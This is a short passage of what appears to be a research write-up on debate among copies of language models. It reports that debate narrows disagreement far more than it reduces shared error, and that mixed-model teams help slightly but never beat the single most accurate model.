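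Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team of copies by 93%, but the variance of the error they shared on each question fell by only 0.9%. Copies that revised privately, without seeing any other answers, improved at least as much. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation, but the copies had mostly converged on the estimate their model tended to give anyway.

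Using different models helped a little more, because their errors on a question were less alike. Mixed teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one of those models. But no mixed team did better than the most accurate model by itself.
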